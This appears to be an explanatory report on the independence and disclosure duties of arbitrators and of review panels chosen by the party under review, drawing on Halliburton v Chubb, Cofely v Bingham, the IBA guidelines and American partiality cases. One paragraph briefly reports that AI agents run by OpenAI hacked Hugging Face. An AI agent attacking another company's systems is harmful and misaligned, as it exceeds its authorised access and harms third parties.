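# Independence and disclosure in review panels chosen by the party under review

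## What is a review panel chosen by the party under review, and why is its independence in doubt?

A review panel chosen by the party under review is a group of outsiders who judge or investigate the conduct of a person, company or government that helped select them. Arbitral tribunals, which are private courts that the parties to a dispute set up by contract, have the most developed rules. Each side usually names one of the three members. A board also chooses its own reviewer when it hires a law firm to investigate an executive's conduct, as does a plant operator that brings in engineers to explain an explosion. In each case, people who have to rely on the findings may wonder whether different reviewers would have reached different ones.

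The worry goes back to one of the oldest rules in law, that nobody may be judge in their own cause. The rule has Roman origins, and the English jurist Edward Coke gave it its familiar Latin wording in the 17th century. Courts have applied it strictly. In 1852 the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, should not have heard a canal company's case against a landowner because he owned shares in the company, although nobody suggested that this had influenced him.

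Choosing the judge does not give a party as much control as judging its own case, because the person chosen may own no shares in the party and owe it no favours. The US Supreme Court considered such a choice in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009). A West Virginia jury had found the coal company Massey liable for $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman spent about $3 million to help elect a lawyer, Brent Benjamin, to the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won, refused three times to step aside, and voted with the majority when the court threw out the verdict by three votes to two. The US Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that he should have withdrawn. The majority reasoned that fears like those behind the rule against judging one's own case can arise when "a man chooses the judge in his own cause" without the other parties'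 consent. They made no finding that Benjamin was biased.

The ruling is limited. It concerns public judges under the American constitution, the majority called the facts extreme, and the dissenters thought the test too vague to apply. But the condition about consent is also useful outside American courts, because arbitration depends on consent.

### How two sides build a tribunal

The Model Law on arbitration, published by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2008) as a template for national statutes, contains the standard procedure for appointing arbitrators. The parties may agree on any number of arbitrators and any way of appointing them. If they have agreed on neither, each party names one arbitrator, and those two name a third, who normally chairs. If a party fails to name its arbitrator within thirty days of the other side's request, or the two arbitrators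 cannot agree on a third within thirty days, either party can ask a court or another designated body to make the appointment. This outside body, which lawyers call an appointing authority, must consider what is likely to produce an independent and impartial arbitrator, and whether the third arbitrator should come from a country other than the parties' own.

The arbitration behind the UK Supreme Court's *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020) followed this pattern. Halliburton, an American oil services company, claimed on its liability policy with Chubb after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and Chubb refused to pay. Under the policy, such disputes went to three arbitrators in London. Halliburton named a law professor from Boston and Chubb named an American insurance executive, but the two could not agree on a chair. Each side then proposed several candidates to the High Court,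 which appointed Kenneth Rokison, an English barrister from Chubb's list. Halliburton had objected, partly because insurers repeatedly appointed barristers and retired judges they knew. So a neutral chair may start out as one side's candidate, even when a court appoints them.

The law tolerates party choice largely because both sides have agreed to it. England's Arbitration Act 1996 starts from the principle that parties should be free to agree how their disputes are resolved, subject to the safeguards the public interest requires. Parties also tend to want people who know their trade, and they are often better placed than a court clerk to find them. The two sides also have equal power, since each appoints one member, neither controls the chair, and each can object to anyone on the tribunal.

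Lawyers disagree about what this symmetry is for. In English law, an arbitrator named by one side owes that side no allegiance and must be as impartial as the chair, so all three members of the tribunal are meant to be impartial, even though the parties chose two of them. Some American courts have taken a different view. In a 2018 insurance case that the UK Supreme Court discussed, a federal appeals court accepted that parties expect their appointees to act almost as advocates, and it held them to a looser standard than the neutral member. On this view, the tribunal is fair because the appointees' leanings offset each other and a neutral member holds the deciding vote. *Are unilateral appointments defensible?* (Mourre, 2010) summarises a 2010 lecture by the arbitration scholar Jan Paulsson, who holds that appointment by one side is incompatible with impartial justice.

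### When only one side chooses

In the explosion example, the plant operator picks all three engineers, pays them and writes their instructions. The injured workers, the neighbours and the regulator have no say in the choice and have not consented to it. No other party appoints an engineer or a chair who could offset a leaning in the operator's choices. The American justification, that partisans balance each other, therefore does not apply. The case for the panel's independence rests entirely on the English justification, that each engineer will be impartial regardless of who appointed them.

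Under the Model Law, only a party can object to an arbitrator, and a one-sided panel has only one party, the operator. A party also cannot object to its own appointee except for reasons it learned after the appointment. If the operator copied these rules word for word, only the operator could object to the ties of an engineer it had hired, and only to ties it learned of after the appointment. This is an inference from the text, since UNCITRAL wrote for disputes with two sides and had no cause to deal with such panels. It suggests that arbitral rules cannot be applied to one-sided panels unless someone else receives the right to object.

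### How selection can bias a panel

The simplest way to influence a panel is to choose people who already agree with you. Martin Hunter, an arbitration specialist, wrote in a 1986 article quoted by the UK Supreme Court that he looked for a party-nominated arbitrator with the "maximum predisposition towards my client" and the "minimum appearance of bias". This can work without anyone being dishonest. Suppose ten competent engineers disagree about whether a type of valve is dangerous, and four of them think it safe. An operator that hires one of the four will get a sincere but predictable report. A search for financial ties would find nothing, because the engineer held that view before being paid.

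The hope of future work can influence arbitrators after they are appointed. Unlike judges, who hold public office, draw a salary from taxes and are hard to dismiss, arbitrators serve for one case, and many depend on the next appointment for a good part of their living. The UK Supreme Court acknowledged this and thought that it might make arbitrators reluctant to manage a case firmly against the wishes of the lawyers in front of them. But a fee alone proves little. The Court of Appeal had pointed out earlier in the case that if a fee disqualified an arbitrator, one could object to every party-appointed arbitrator.

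Who can offer the next job matters more. In arbitration, either side might, so the arbitrator has an incentive to favor both, though not equally. An insurer that arbitrates every year is a repeat player, with far more work to offer than a policyholder that arbitrates once. On the operator's panel, reviewers have an incentive to favor only the operator. Concern for reputation reduces this incentive somewhat, since a client who wants the public to believe a report gains little from a reviewer known for leniency. How much it does so depends on whether outsiders can tell a lenient report from an accurate one.

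The party under review can distort a panel's findings by controlling its scope and access to evidence, even if every member is beyond reproach. If the operator asks engineers to study only the day of the explosion, they may correctly report that a technician opened the wrong valve but leave out five years of cuts to the maintenance budget. Arbitration has a remedy because the Model Law entitles each party to a full opportunity to present its case, so each side can supply what the other omits. A panel chosen by one party has no opposing side to do this. Readers would need to see the engineers' instructions and a list of what they requested but did not get; even full disclosure of the engineers' finances would not help here.

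### The vocabulary of the rules

The rules on these problems use six terms, and a small dispute illustrates most of them. A grain merchant and a shipowner are arbitrating over a spoiled cargo, and the merchant names a marine surveyor as its arbitrator.

Independence is the absence of financial, professional or personal ties that could influence a decision-maker. If the surveyor earns a fifth of her income from the merchant, she is not independent, even if she has an open mind. Impartiality is the absence of a leaning towards one side. A surveyor who has never met the merchant but is convinced that shipowners always neglect their holds is independent but not impartial. Under the Model Law, a party can object on either ground. The English Act mentions only impartiality, so in England a tie matters only to the extent that it casts doubt on impartiality.

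Apparent bias exists where a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, whether or not there is any. In the classic English example, from 1923, the High Court quashed a motorcyclist's conviction for dangerous driving because the magistrates' clerk belonged to a firm of solicitors that was acting against the motorcyclist over the same accident. It did so even though the magistrates had not consulted the clerk about the verdict. Courts judge appearances because bias may be unconscious, in which case the person who has it will sincerely deny it and nobody else can prove it. The observer is, however, "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious", a phrase the UK Supreme Court borrowed from an Australian judge.

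Disclosure means telling those affected about ties and earlier roles that might cause doubt, both before the work begins and while it goes on. Before accepting, the surveyor writes to both the merchant and the shipowner that she inspected two of the merchant's cargoes four years ago. She is not admitting wrongdoing, and the shipowner may well decide that the matter is trivial. But arbitration is private, so without her letter the shipowner might never find out. In *Case Comment*, a note on the Halliburton judgment, Bamforth and Foley (2020) list this privacy first among the features that distinguish arbitrators from judges and make frank disclosure important.

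A challenge is a formal request to remove a decision-maker for lack of independence or impartiality. If the shipowner reads the letter and finds the tie troubling, it can ask the tribunal to remove the surveyor within fifteen days of learning of the problem, under the Model Law's default procedure. Waiver is the loss of the right to object, by consent or by failing to object in time. If the shipowner reads the letter but complains only after losing the case, it is too late. This rule discourages parties from holding back an objection until they see the result. It also assumes that the party knew what it was giving up, which is hard to say of neighbours who have never received a disclosure from the operator's engineers.

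### Deciding a dispute and investigating an incident

The surveyor's tribunal will issue an award that binds the merchant and the shipowner, and the loser will have very little room to reopen it. Halliburton's policy allowed no appeal. English law does let a party challenge an award for serious irregularity, which includes unfair treatment by the tribunal, but a court will not normally hear the facts again.

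The operator's engineers are investigating and will report on what happened and why. Their report will not be binding, so its influence depends on whether the regulator, the insurers and the neighbours believe it. One could conclude that an investigator needs less independence than an arbitrator, since the findings are not binding and a second team can always look again.

There are difficulties with that conclusion. A second team can investigate only if the operator lets it in, and the operator may still hold most of the evidence. An arbitrator also chooses between two rival accounts, each of which an opponent has had every reason to challenge, whereas an investigator may hear only the account of the organisation under review. Finally, a court can remove a biased arbitrator or set aside the award, but a biased report stays in circulation, and readers can only discount it if they know enough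 about the reviewers to see why they should.

AI developers sometimes choose the outside reviewers of their own safety incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on how AI agents run by OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in the three researchers, set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The researchers took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

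## When do repeated appointments by one side put an arbitrator's impartiality in doubt?

A grain merchant that appointed a marine surveyor as its arbitrator may well appoint her again when another cargo spoils, perhaps because she knows how grain rots and runs hearings quickly, or because she found for the merchant last time. The shipowner on the other side cannot tell which from the number of her appointments, so arbitral rules use that number mainly to decide what she must disclose. Courts and tribunals have disagreed about whether repeat appointments justify removing her.

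### The IBA's lists

Lawyers usually cite the thresholds in the Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration, which the International Bar Association, a worldwide body of lawyers, first published in 2004. The current version, IBA (2024), is not law, and any national statute or arbitral rules that apply to a case override it.

The IBA uses one test for removal and a looser one for disclosure. An arbitrator must step down if a reasonable third person who knew the facts would think it likely that something other than the merits may influence the decision. Arbitrators must disclose facts that may raise doubts "in the eyes of the parties", so they have to disclose many ties that would not disqualify them. The IBA applies both tests to common situations in three colour-coded lists, but the lists are examples and the general tests prevail over them.

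The Red List covers conflicts that a reasonable outsider would regard as real, and it has two parts. If the surveyor sits on the merchant's board, she cannot serve even if the shipowner agrees, because she would be judging her own case. If she has already given the merchant an expert opinion on the spoiled cargo, she can serve only if everyone involved knows about it and both sides expressly agree. The Orange List covers situations that may raise doubts, depending on the facts. She must disclose these, and if the shipowner does not object within thirty days, the IBA treats the shipowner as having accepted her. She does not need to disclose anything on the Green List, such as belonging to the same professional association as the merchant's lawyer or having once sat with that lawyer as an arbitrator.

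Entry 3.1.3 of the IBA's Orange List requires an arbitrator to disclose that one of the parties, or an affiliate, has appointed her two or more times within the past three years. Entry 3.2.8 requires disclosure of appointments by the same counsel or law firm only when there have been more than three in that period. The IBA does not explain the difference. A likely reason is that a law firm acts for many clients, so its appointments need not reflect any one party's wish to have a friendly arbitrator. But a firm with a large arbitration practice can also give an arbitrator more regular work than any of its clients can.

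Suppose the merchant appointed the surveyor in 2024 and its subsidiary appointed her in 2025. If the merchant appoints her again in 2026, she has to disclose both earlier appointments. If the only earlier appointment was in 2025, it is less clear whether she has to disclose it, because the wording does not settle whether the new appointment counts as one of the two that require disclosure. She would be wise to disclose it, since the IBA wants arbitrators to resolve any doubt in favour of disclosure.

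The IBA also requires an arbitrator to disclose having helped a party with mock trials or hearing preparation two or more times in three years. The threshold is again more than three for such work from the same counsel and for appointments as an expert.

A single separate arbitration is enough for entry 3.1.5 to apply if it involves one of the parties and concerns a related issue, and the arbitrator is sitting or acting as counsel in it or has done so in the past three years. The IBA notes that arbitrators may also need to disclose repeat appointments from before the three-year look-back period (the time that a disclosure must cover), and any new appointment they receive from a party or its lawyers while the case is still running.

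None of these entries creates a presumption that the arbitrator should leave the case. They are also crude, because they are based on the number of appointments and not on the share of an arbitrator's work those appointments make up. Two appointments from the merchant matter much more to a surveyor who receives no others than to one who receives fifty a year.

### A quarter of an arbitrator's income

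The share of an arbitrator's work and income that came from one source was central to an English case about construction fees. The construction company Cofely had hired the claims consultants Knowles to pursue claims over delays to energy works for London's Olympic Park. Cofely then settled the claims without involving Knowles, which demanded at least £3.5 million in fees. Under their contract, a professional body would name a single arbitrator. Knowles asked the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators for Anthony Bingham, a barrister who had worked in the building trade. Cofely objected and proposed someone else, but the institute appointed Bingham in February 2013. That August he ordered Cofely to pay £1 million on part of the claim, and Cofely paid.

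Cofely became suspicious after a judgment in another case in November 2014. In that case, a Knowles employee had asked an appointing authority for an adjudicator, someone who gives quick provisional rulings in construction disputes. He stated on the application form that numerous candidates had conflicts of interest, and later explained that he largely used that part of the form as "a pre-emptive rejection list". The authority appointed Bingham.

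Cofely asked Knowles and Bingham how much work had passed between them. Over three years, 25 of Bingham's 137 appointments (18%) were in cases involving Knowles. Those cases earned him £284,593.75 of his £1,146,939 income as an arbitrator and adjudicator, or 25%. Knowles was a party in only three of them and represented the claimant in the other 22.

In *Cofely Limited v. Anthony Bingham et al*, Hamblen (2016) rejected Bingham's argument that the figures were irrelevant because appointing bodies, not Knowles, had chosen him each time. The judge observed that, by that logic, there would be no cause for concern even if all of Bingham's income came from Knowles cases. Knowles could steer the appointing bodies' choices. It sometimes put Bingham's name forward, and it also asked for people who were both barristers and quantity surveyors, the specialists who measure and price building work. One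 appointing body's list of 109 candidates included only five practising barristers who fitted that description. In 16 of the 25 cases, Knowles had asked the appointing body to exclude other people.

The exclusions also mattered because an arbitrator who displeased Knowles might be blacklisted and lose all future work from its cases. Bingham would have lost a quarter of his income. Hamblen did not need to find that Bingham had ever thought about this, since apparent bias was enough to remove him.

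Bingham's reaction added to the doubts about his impartiality. He avoided Cofely's questions, called a hearing at Knowles's offices and repeatedly asked Cofely's barrister "so what?" about the figures. He then ruled that he had no conflict of interest, although neither side had asked for a ruling. In his statement to the court, he still did not see why anyone would want the information. Hamblen thought this lack of awareness increased the risk of unconscious bias, and held that Cofely had established grounds for removing him.

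Hamblen relied on the figures, the steering of appointments and Bingham's conduct together. He did not say whether the income alone would have been enough, so the judgment does not make 25% of income a threshold. He also found nothing untoward in the £1 million award. But he took a broad view of the Orange List. He thought the three cases in which Knowles was a party were enough to require disclosure, although Knowles had not formally appointed Bingham in any of the cases. An arbitrator who counts only formal appointments could therefore miss cases that require disclosure.

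### Two more cases from the same explosion

In *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered an arbitrator who had failed to disclose only two appointments. Kenneth Rokison was chairing Halliburton's arbitration against Chubb when he accepted both, which also arose from the Deepwater Horizon disaster, without telling Halliburton. In one, Chubb appointed him to hear a claim by Transocean, the rig's owner, which held the same type of policy. In the other, Transocean and a different insurer nominated him jointly.

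The concern here was more about access to the arbitrator than about income. If Chubb argued a similar point in both of its cases, it could see how Rokison responded in one and adjust its argument in the other. Halliburton could not do this because it had no part in the Transocean hearings. It also could not ask for safeguards while it did not know about the appointments.

The court held that accepting overlapping appointments with only one common party can give rise to an appearance of bias. If the appointments might reasonably do so, English law requires the arbitrator to disclose them unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Rokison breached this duty, which is part of an arbitrator's statutory obligation to be fair and impartial.

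Rokison nevertheless kept his position. The judges assessed his duty to disclose on the facts when the duty arose, but assessed the possibility of bias on what was known at the hearing to remove him. By then, several facts weighed against a finding of bias. It had not been clear when the duty arose that the law required disclosure, and the Transocean arbitrations had begun several months after Halliburton's. When Halliburton complained, Rokison explained that a preliminary issue would probably dispose of both later cases and that he would consider resigning from them if it did not. The issue did dispose of them, so Chubb was unlikely to gain anything from the overlap. The court also found no secret payment and no reason to infer unconscious ill will towards Halliburton.

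Some of these reasons will not help future arbitrators. The duty to disclose is now clear in England, so the same silence today should count more heavily against an arbitrator. The reliance on later events is more troubling. When Rokison accepted the Transocean appointments, Halliburton could not protect itself against the risk that those cases would run to full hearings. The cases ended early, which reduced the harm but did not make his silence any more reasonable at the time.

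### Trades with few arbitrators

In some trades, an arbitrator who refused overlapping appointments would get very little work. The London Maritime Arbitrators Association (LMAA) and the Grain and Feed Trade Association (GAFTA) told the UK Supreme Court this when they intervened in Halliburton's case. In their fields, one incident often leads to several arbitrations. Commodities are also traded through string contracts, in which each buyer sells the same goods on to the next. If the grain is mouldy, the last buyer claims against its seller, who claims against the previous seller, and so on up the string. Appointing the same arbitrator throughout saves the parties from presenting the same evidence repeatedly and lowers the chance of contradictory awards.

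Neither association's rules required arbitrators to disclose multiple related appointments. The two bodies argued that disclosure should be necessary only where an appearance of bias was at least arguable, and the court accepted that their trades had an established custom. The reasoning rests on consent. According to *Halliburton v Chubb in the Supreme Court challenging times*, a note by the London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court, the market in which parties contract can imply how much independence they expect of their arbitrators. A grain trader who signs a GAFTA contract therefore accepts the trade's customs. The court did not extend the same treatment to Halliburton's insurance policy, under which an arbitrator in Rokison's position had to disclose such appointments.

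The IBA has its own exception for small pools, in a footnote to entry 3.1.3, and worded it more cautiously in 2024. *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration*, by the law firm Aceris Law, compares the 2014 and 2024 texts. Under the 2014 text, maritime, sports and commodities arbitrators did not have to disclose frequent appointments by the same party if such appointments were customary and all the parties should have known of the custom. Under the 2024 text, disclosure "may still be desirable", although its scope and the consequences of repeat appointments may differ from those in other fields. The footnote now also mentions the lists from which parties in some fields must pick arbitrators.

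In *V v K* (2025), the English Commercial Court confirmed that repeat appointments in London Maritime Arbitrators Association (LMAA) cases do not automatically imply bias. Misra and Adams, in *A big fish in a small pond?*, read the judgment as a sign that the threshold for challenging an award on that ground is high.

A small pool explains why the same names recur, but it doesn't make an arbitrator less dependent on a large customer. In a trade with ten arbitrators and one dominant shipping line, an arbitrator could lose more by falling out with the line than they would in a large market. A party can also use the small-pool argument when it has made the pool small itself. Knowles correctly told the court that the world of construction professionals was relatively small, but its own demand for barristers who were also quantity surveyors had made the pool that included Bingham much smaller.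 And custom can only bind people who know of it. A farmers' cooperative in its first shipping dispute may not know that the arbitrator hears the shipowner's cases every month.

### Does the number matter by itself?

The sharpest disagreement about repeated appointments comes from foreign investors' claims against Venezuela. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body, administered these claims. Its rules allowed an arbitrator's removal only if the challenger showed a manifest lack of the qualities an arbitrator needs, including independent judgment. Between December 2010 and May 2011, three decisions rejected challenges to arbitrators whom Venezuela or its lawyers had appointed before, but for different reasons.

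In *Tidewater v Venezuela*, a company that ran vessels for the oil industry objected to Brigitte Stern, a French law professor whom Venezuela had also appointed in three other cases. Her two fellow arbitrators, who decided the objection, started from the position that several appointments by one party in unrelated cases are neutral, because the arbitrator performs the same independent task each time. They considered the question one of substance, which counting appointments could not settle. They accepted that the answer might change if the prospect of regular, paid appointments made an arbitrator dependent on a party, or if knowledge gained in another case might influence her.

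In *OPIC Karimum v Venezuela*, an oil investor challenged the arbitrator Philippe Sands, an English barrister and law professor, over his repeat appointments. The other two arbitrators, who decided the challenge, reasoned that a party chooses an arbitrator because it thinks the choice will improve its chances, and that if it keeps choosing the same person, it presumably still thinks so. They therefore treated repeat appointments as evidence in themselves, which anyone deciding a challenge has to weigh. But they did not think Sands had been appointed often enough to meet the ICSID standard for removal.

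Stern faced another challenge in *Universal Compression v Venezuela*. Each side had objected to the other's appointee, so the chairman of ICSID's administrative council decided both objections. He looked for objective facts showing that Stern depended on Venezuela and found none. She had sat in many other ICSID cases and did not need appointments from Venezuela.

The *Tidewater* and *OPIC Karimum* decisions address different risks, so they conflict less than they seem to. In *Tidewater* the arbitrators mainly asked whether the appointments gave Stern a reason to please Venezuela. Four appointments over a busy career may well give her none. In *OPIC Karimum* the arbitrators there asked what the appointments revealed about the party's expectations. A state that returns to the same arbitrator may have noticed that she tends to read investment treaties narrowly, and she may always have done so.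 The appointments would then not make her less financially independent, but they would give the other side some evidence of how she is likely to vote.

*OPIC Karimum* is more persuasive on this second point. Parties spend money and effort choosing arbitrators, so it would be odd to treat their choices as random. But a party's expectations are weak evidence of bias, because the party may misjudge the arbitrator or simply want someone who will read the case papers. Since every challenge failed, none of these decisions establishes how many repeat appointments would be strong enough evidence of bias to justify removal.

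French courts look for a *courant d'affaires*, or continuing business relationship, between the arbitrator and the party. In October 2010 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, considered two arbitrators who had each been appointed repeatedly by companies in one corporate group, one of them 51 times and the other 34. The court held that systematic, frequent and regular appointments over a long period, under comparable contracts, create such a relationship. The arbitrator must then disclose all of it so that the other side can decide whether to object. If he said only that he had sat for the group before, the other side could not tell whether the appointments were occasional or regular.

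### From a count to a doubt

The number of appointments by one side should be judged against the arbitrator's total. Bingham's 25 were significant because he had 137 in all, while Stern's four mattered less because she sat in so many other cases. An arbitrator who discloses only "two previous appointments" has met the IBA's threshold but hasn't given the other side the total it needs to judge their importance.

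The choice of period can also hide a relationship. If a company names the same arbitrator every second year for twenty years, the three-year look-back period at each new appointment contains only one earlier appointment, so on a narrow reading entry 3.1.3 never applies, even after the tenth. The French approach would catch this arrangement because it focuses on regularity over many years. On the form Bingham signed when he accepted his appointment, he left blank the answer to a question about any involvement, "however remote", in the previous five years.

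Income is a better guide to dependence than the number of cases, because cases differ in size. On the figures in Hamblen's judgment, Bingham earned an average of about £11,400 from each Knowles case, compared with about £7,700 from each of his other cases, so Knowles cases made up 18% of his appointments but 25% of his income. But arbitrators regard their earnings as private, and the Orange List does not require them to state what a party's appointments have paid. Cofely got the income figure only after months of letters, once Knowles itself had asked Bingham to provide it.

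An arbitrator's record of finding for one side is weak evidence of bias without a comparison. Bingham had found for Knowles or its client in 18 of the 25 cases (72%). Cofely included this in its argument, but Hamblen did not single it out. Claimants with strong cases may win about as often before any arbitrator. To show that Bingham favoured Knowles, Cofely would have needed to know how he decided similar claims that did not involve Knowles.

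Even one other appointment can matter if the cases share issues. An arbitrator who has ruled for an insurer because a settlement was unreasonable will find it awkward to decide the opposite on the same facts a month later. The arbitrator may come to the second case with a settled view, or with evidence that one side has never seen. Disclosing only the number of appointments will not reveal this risk.

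Concealment is the hardest factor to weigh. The IBA's position is that only the undisclosed facts can make an arbitrator partial, not the silence itself. English judges go a little further and treat a failure to disclose as one factor that a fair-minded observer would consider. The two positions are close in theory, but in practice an observer will naturally ask why the arbitrator kept quiet. Rokison and Bingham had both failed to disclose appointments that they should have. Rokison answered the complaint calmly and said he would consider giving up the later cases. Bingham treated a polite request for figures as an attack, and Hamblen counted that response against him.

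## What must an arbitrator ask about and disclose?

Rokison and Bingham both knew about the appointments they failed to disclose. But an arbitrator may also fail to disclose a tie because she does not know about it. Suppose the marine surveyor in the grain dispute works for a firm with two hundred inspectors, and nobody has told her that its Rotterdam office has just won a contract to inspect the merchant's silos. Whether her silence breaks a rule depends on whether she had a duty to look for such ties, and legal systems disagree about that.

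### The duty to look

Under the IBA's guidelines, the arbitrator must make reasonable enquiries. If she makes none, her failure to disclose "is not excused by lack of knowledge". The guidelines also treat her, in principle, as bearing the identity of her firm or employer, so she has to look beyond her own files. The firm's structure and the kind of work it does for the merchant still affect whether the contract matters in the end.

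The IBA does not say what a reasonable search involves. The commentary to UNCITRAL's *Code of Conduct for Arbitrators in International Investment Dispute Resolution* (2024) is more specific. UNCITRAL adopted the code in 2023 for disputes between foreign investors and states. Arbitrators are to review relevant documents they already have, run conflict checks (searches of client records for the names in the case) and, when in doubt, ask those involved for more information. An arbitrator who made all reasonable efforts but still missed something need not resign over it. The surveyor would probably have to search the firm's client list for the merchant and its affiliates, which would turn up the Rotterdam contract, but would hardly have to question two hundred colleagues about their friends.

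In English law, the duty of disclosure from Halliburton's case is now statutory. The Arbitration Act 2025 added it to the 1996 Act as section 23A, with effect from 1 August 2025. An arbitrator must disclose circumstances that might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts about her impartiality. The duty begins when someone approaches her about an appointment and lasts throughout the case. According to *The Arbitration Act 2025*, a note by the London law firm Carter-Ruck, the new section settles a previously open question by making the duty cover what she ought reasonably to know as well as what she actually knows.

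Section 23A does not list required searches, so courts will have to decide what a particular arbitrator ought to have known. A partner in a firm with a searchable client database will presumably have less excuse than someone who works alone. The section is also mandatory, so the parties cannot agree to release the arbitrator from the duty to disclose, though trade customs may still affect what would reasonably cause doubt.

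### The American duty and its origin

The Federal Arbitration Act, the main American arbitration statute, allows a court to set aside an award for "evident partiality" in the arbitrators. The Act does not mention disclosure, but the US Supreme Court derived a duty to disclose from that phrase in *Commonwealth Coatings v Continental Casualty* (1968).

The case concerned a painting job in Puerto Rico. A subcontractor claimed payment from the company that had guaranteed the main contractor's debts. The two party-appointed arbitrators chose an engineering consultant as the third. The main contractor was a regular customer of the consultant and had paid him about $12,000 over four or five years, including for work on the projects in dispute. They had done no business for about a year before the arbitration. The subcontractor learned of this only after losing, and it did not accuse the consultant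 of actual bias.

The court set the award aside by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that arbitrators must "disclose to the parties any dealings that might create an impression of possible bias". He thought courts should guard the impartiality of arbitrators even more carefully than that of judges, since arbitrators decide both law and fact and their awards are hard to appeal. Justice Byron White joined Black's opinion but added a narrower one. He thought arbitrators are often valuable because they do business in the trade. In his view, they must disclose a substantial interest in a firm that has done more than trivial business with a party, but not trivial dealings. The dissenters objected to presuming partiality from an innocent failure to disclose.

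Lower courts still disagree about how much of Black's opinion binds them, because White supplied one of the votes needed for a majority. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asks whether the undisclosed facts create a reasonable impression of partiality. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, uses a test that is harder to meet, asking whether a reasonable person would have to conclude that the arbitrator was partial.

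The consultant in *Commonwealth Coatings* knew who his customers were, so the court did not have to decide whether an arbitrator must search for ties. The Ninth Circuit faced that question in *Schmitz v Zilveti* (1994). Investors had lost an arbitration involving a brokerage owned by the Prudential insurance company. One arbitrator was a lawyer who had checked his firm's records for the brokerage but not for its parent, which the firm had represented in at least nineteen cases over 35 years. The court set the award aside even though the arbitrator did not know about that work, partly because arbitrators were supposed to make a reasonable effort to find such ties under the securities industry's arbitration rules.

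The Eleventh Circuit, in the south-east, took the opposite view in *Gianelli Money Purchase Plan v ADM Investor Services* (1998). It held that, without an actual conflict, a court can set aside an award for evident partiality only if the arbitrator knew of facts suggesting a conflict and did not disclose them. The arbitrator in that case had not known of his law firm's past ties to one side, so the court found no evident partiality.

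In *Applied Industrial Materials v Ovalar* (2007), the Second Circuit held that an arbitrator with reason to think that a significant conflict might exist must either investigate or tell the parties about the suspicion and say that he will not investigate. The chair of the tribunal, who ran a shipping group, told the parties during the case that one of its offices was discussing a contract with one party's corporate group. He then arranged to learn nothing more about it, without telling the parties he had done so. The business had already brought in about $275,000. The chair had neither investigated nor said that he would not, and the court upheld a decision to set the award aside.

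Different courts would thus reach different results on the Rotterdam contract. Under *Gianelli* the surveyor's ignorance protects her. Under *Ovalar* it protects her unless something had given her reason to suspect a tie. Under *Schmitz* it may not protect her, at least if the arbitration rules required a search.

*Gianelli* is right that a contract the surveyor has never heard of cannot influence her. But a court has to rely largely on her word that she had not heard of it, and a rule that protects ignorance gives her a reason not to look. She may also learn of the contract halfway through the case, when replacing her would be far more expensive. *Ovalar* only partly solves these problems. If she announces that she will not investigate, the shipowner is warned but cannot do the search itself, because it has no access to her firm's client records. The IBA's rule is better because it assigns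 the search to the person who can do it most easily.

### What the disclosure must contain

Once the surveyor has searched, she has to decide what to disclose. Some rules leave this largely to her judgment, while others list information she must give whether or not it worries anyone.

UNCITRAL's code uses both methods. It requires arbitrators to disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts, however old, and adds a minimum list of information they must disclose whether or not it raises doubts. The list is included because apparently harmless information may help the parties identify a conflict. The investment-dispute centre ICSID also uses a declaration with set headings. Under ICSID's *Chapter II Establishment of the Tribunal* (2024), a party must report any outside funder, usually an investor who pays for a claim in return for a share of the proceeds. ICSID passes this notice to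 the arbitrators so they can consider it when making their declarations.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which administers commercial arbitrations worldwide, relies on a general test. Its latest rules, in force from 1 June 2026, keep the same test for disclosure but now state two principles previously found only in guidance (ICC, 2026). The first, which the IBA shares, is that any doubt should be resolved in favour of disclosure. The second is that a disclosure does not by itself establish a lack of independence or impartiality. This is meant to reassure arbitrators who fear that disclosing something will lose them the appointment.

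California has both a statute and a set of ethics standards, which the state courts' policymaking body, the Judicial Council, adopted in 2002. They apply to neutral arbitrators, meaning those chosen by the parties jointly, by the parties' own appointees, or by a court in their place.

| Rules | Who must disclose | What they must disclose | To whom | Look-back period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA guidelines, 2024 | Every arbitrator | Facts that may raise doubts in the parties' eyes, with examples in the Orange List | The parties, fellow arbitrators and, if its rules require it, the institution | Three years for many listed ties; no limit under the general test |
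| ICSID rules, 2022 | Every arbitrator, in a signed declaration | Significant relationships with parties, their lawyers, fellow arbitrators and funders; all investor-state cases; other facts that might reasonably cause doubt | The centre, which passes the declaration to the parties | Five years for relationships; no limit for investor-state cases |
| UNCITRAL code, 2023 | Candidates and arbitrators | Relationships, financial interests, investment cases, and every appointment by a party or its lawyers, plus anything likely to cause justifiable doubts | The parties, fellow arbitrators and any administering institution | Five years for relationships, cases and appointments; no limit under the general test |
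| ICC rules, 2026 | Candidates and arbitrators | Facts that might call independence into question in the parties' eyes, or cause reasonable doubts about impartiality | The ICC's secretariat, which informs the parties | No fixed period |
| California's statute and ethics standards | Neutral arbitrators | Matters that could cause reasonable doubt, including earlier cases with a party or its lawyer and their results | The parties, within ten days of notice of the proposed appointment | Five years for earlier arbitrations; other periods for other ties |

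These differences would matter in the grain dispute if the merchant had appointed the surveyor once before, four years ago. The IBA's entry on repeat appointments would not apply, but UNCITRAL's minimum list would if the parties had adopted the code, because it includes a single appointment within five years. An older ICC list of circumstances for arbitrators to consider includes past appointments by a party, its affiliates or its lawyers, with no minimum number.

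Disclosing too much can obscure an important connection. If the surveyor lists the merchant's silo contract among forty trivial contacts, the shipowner might miss it or waste money objecting to the others. To try to limit this, UNCITRAL does not normally count membership of the same professional association as a professional relationship, or having been in the same class at school as a close personal one.

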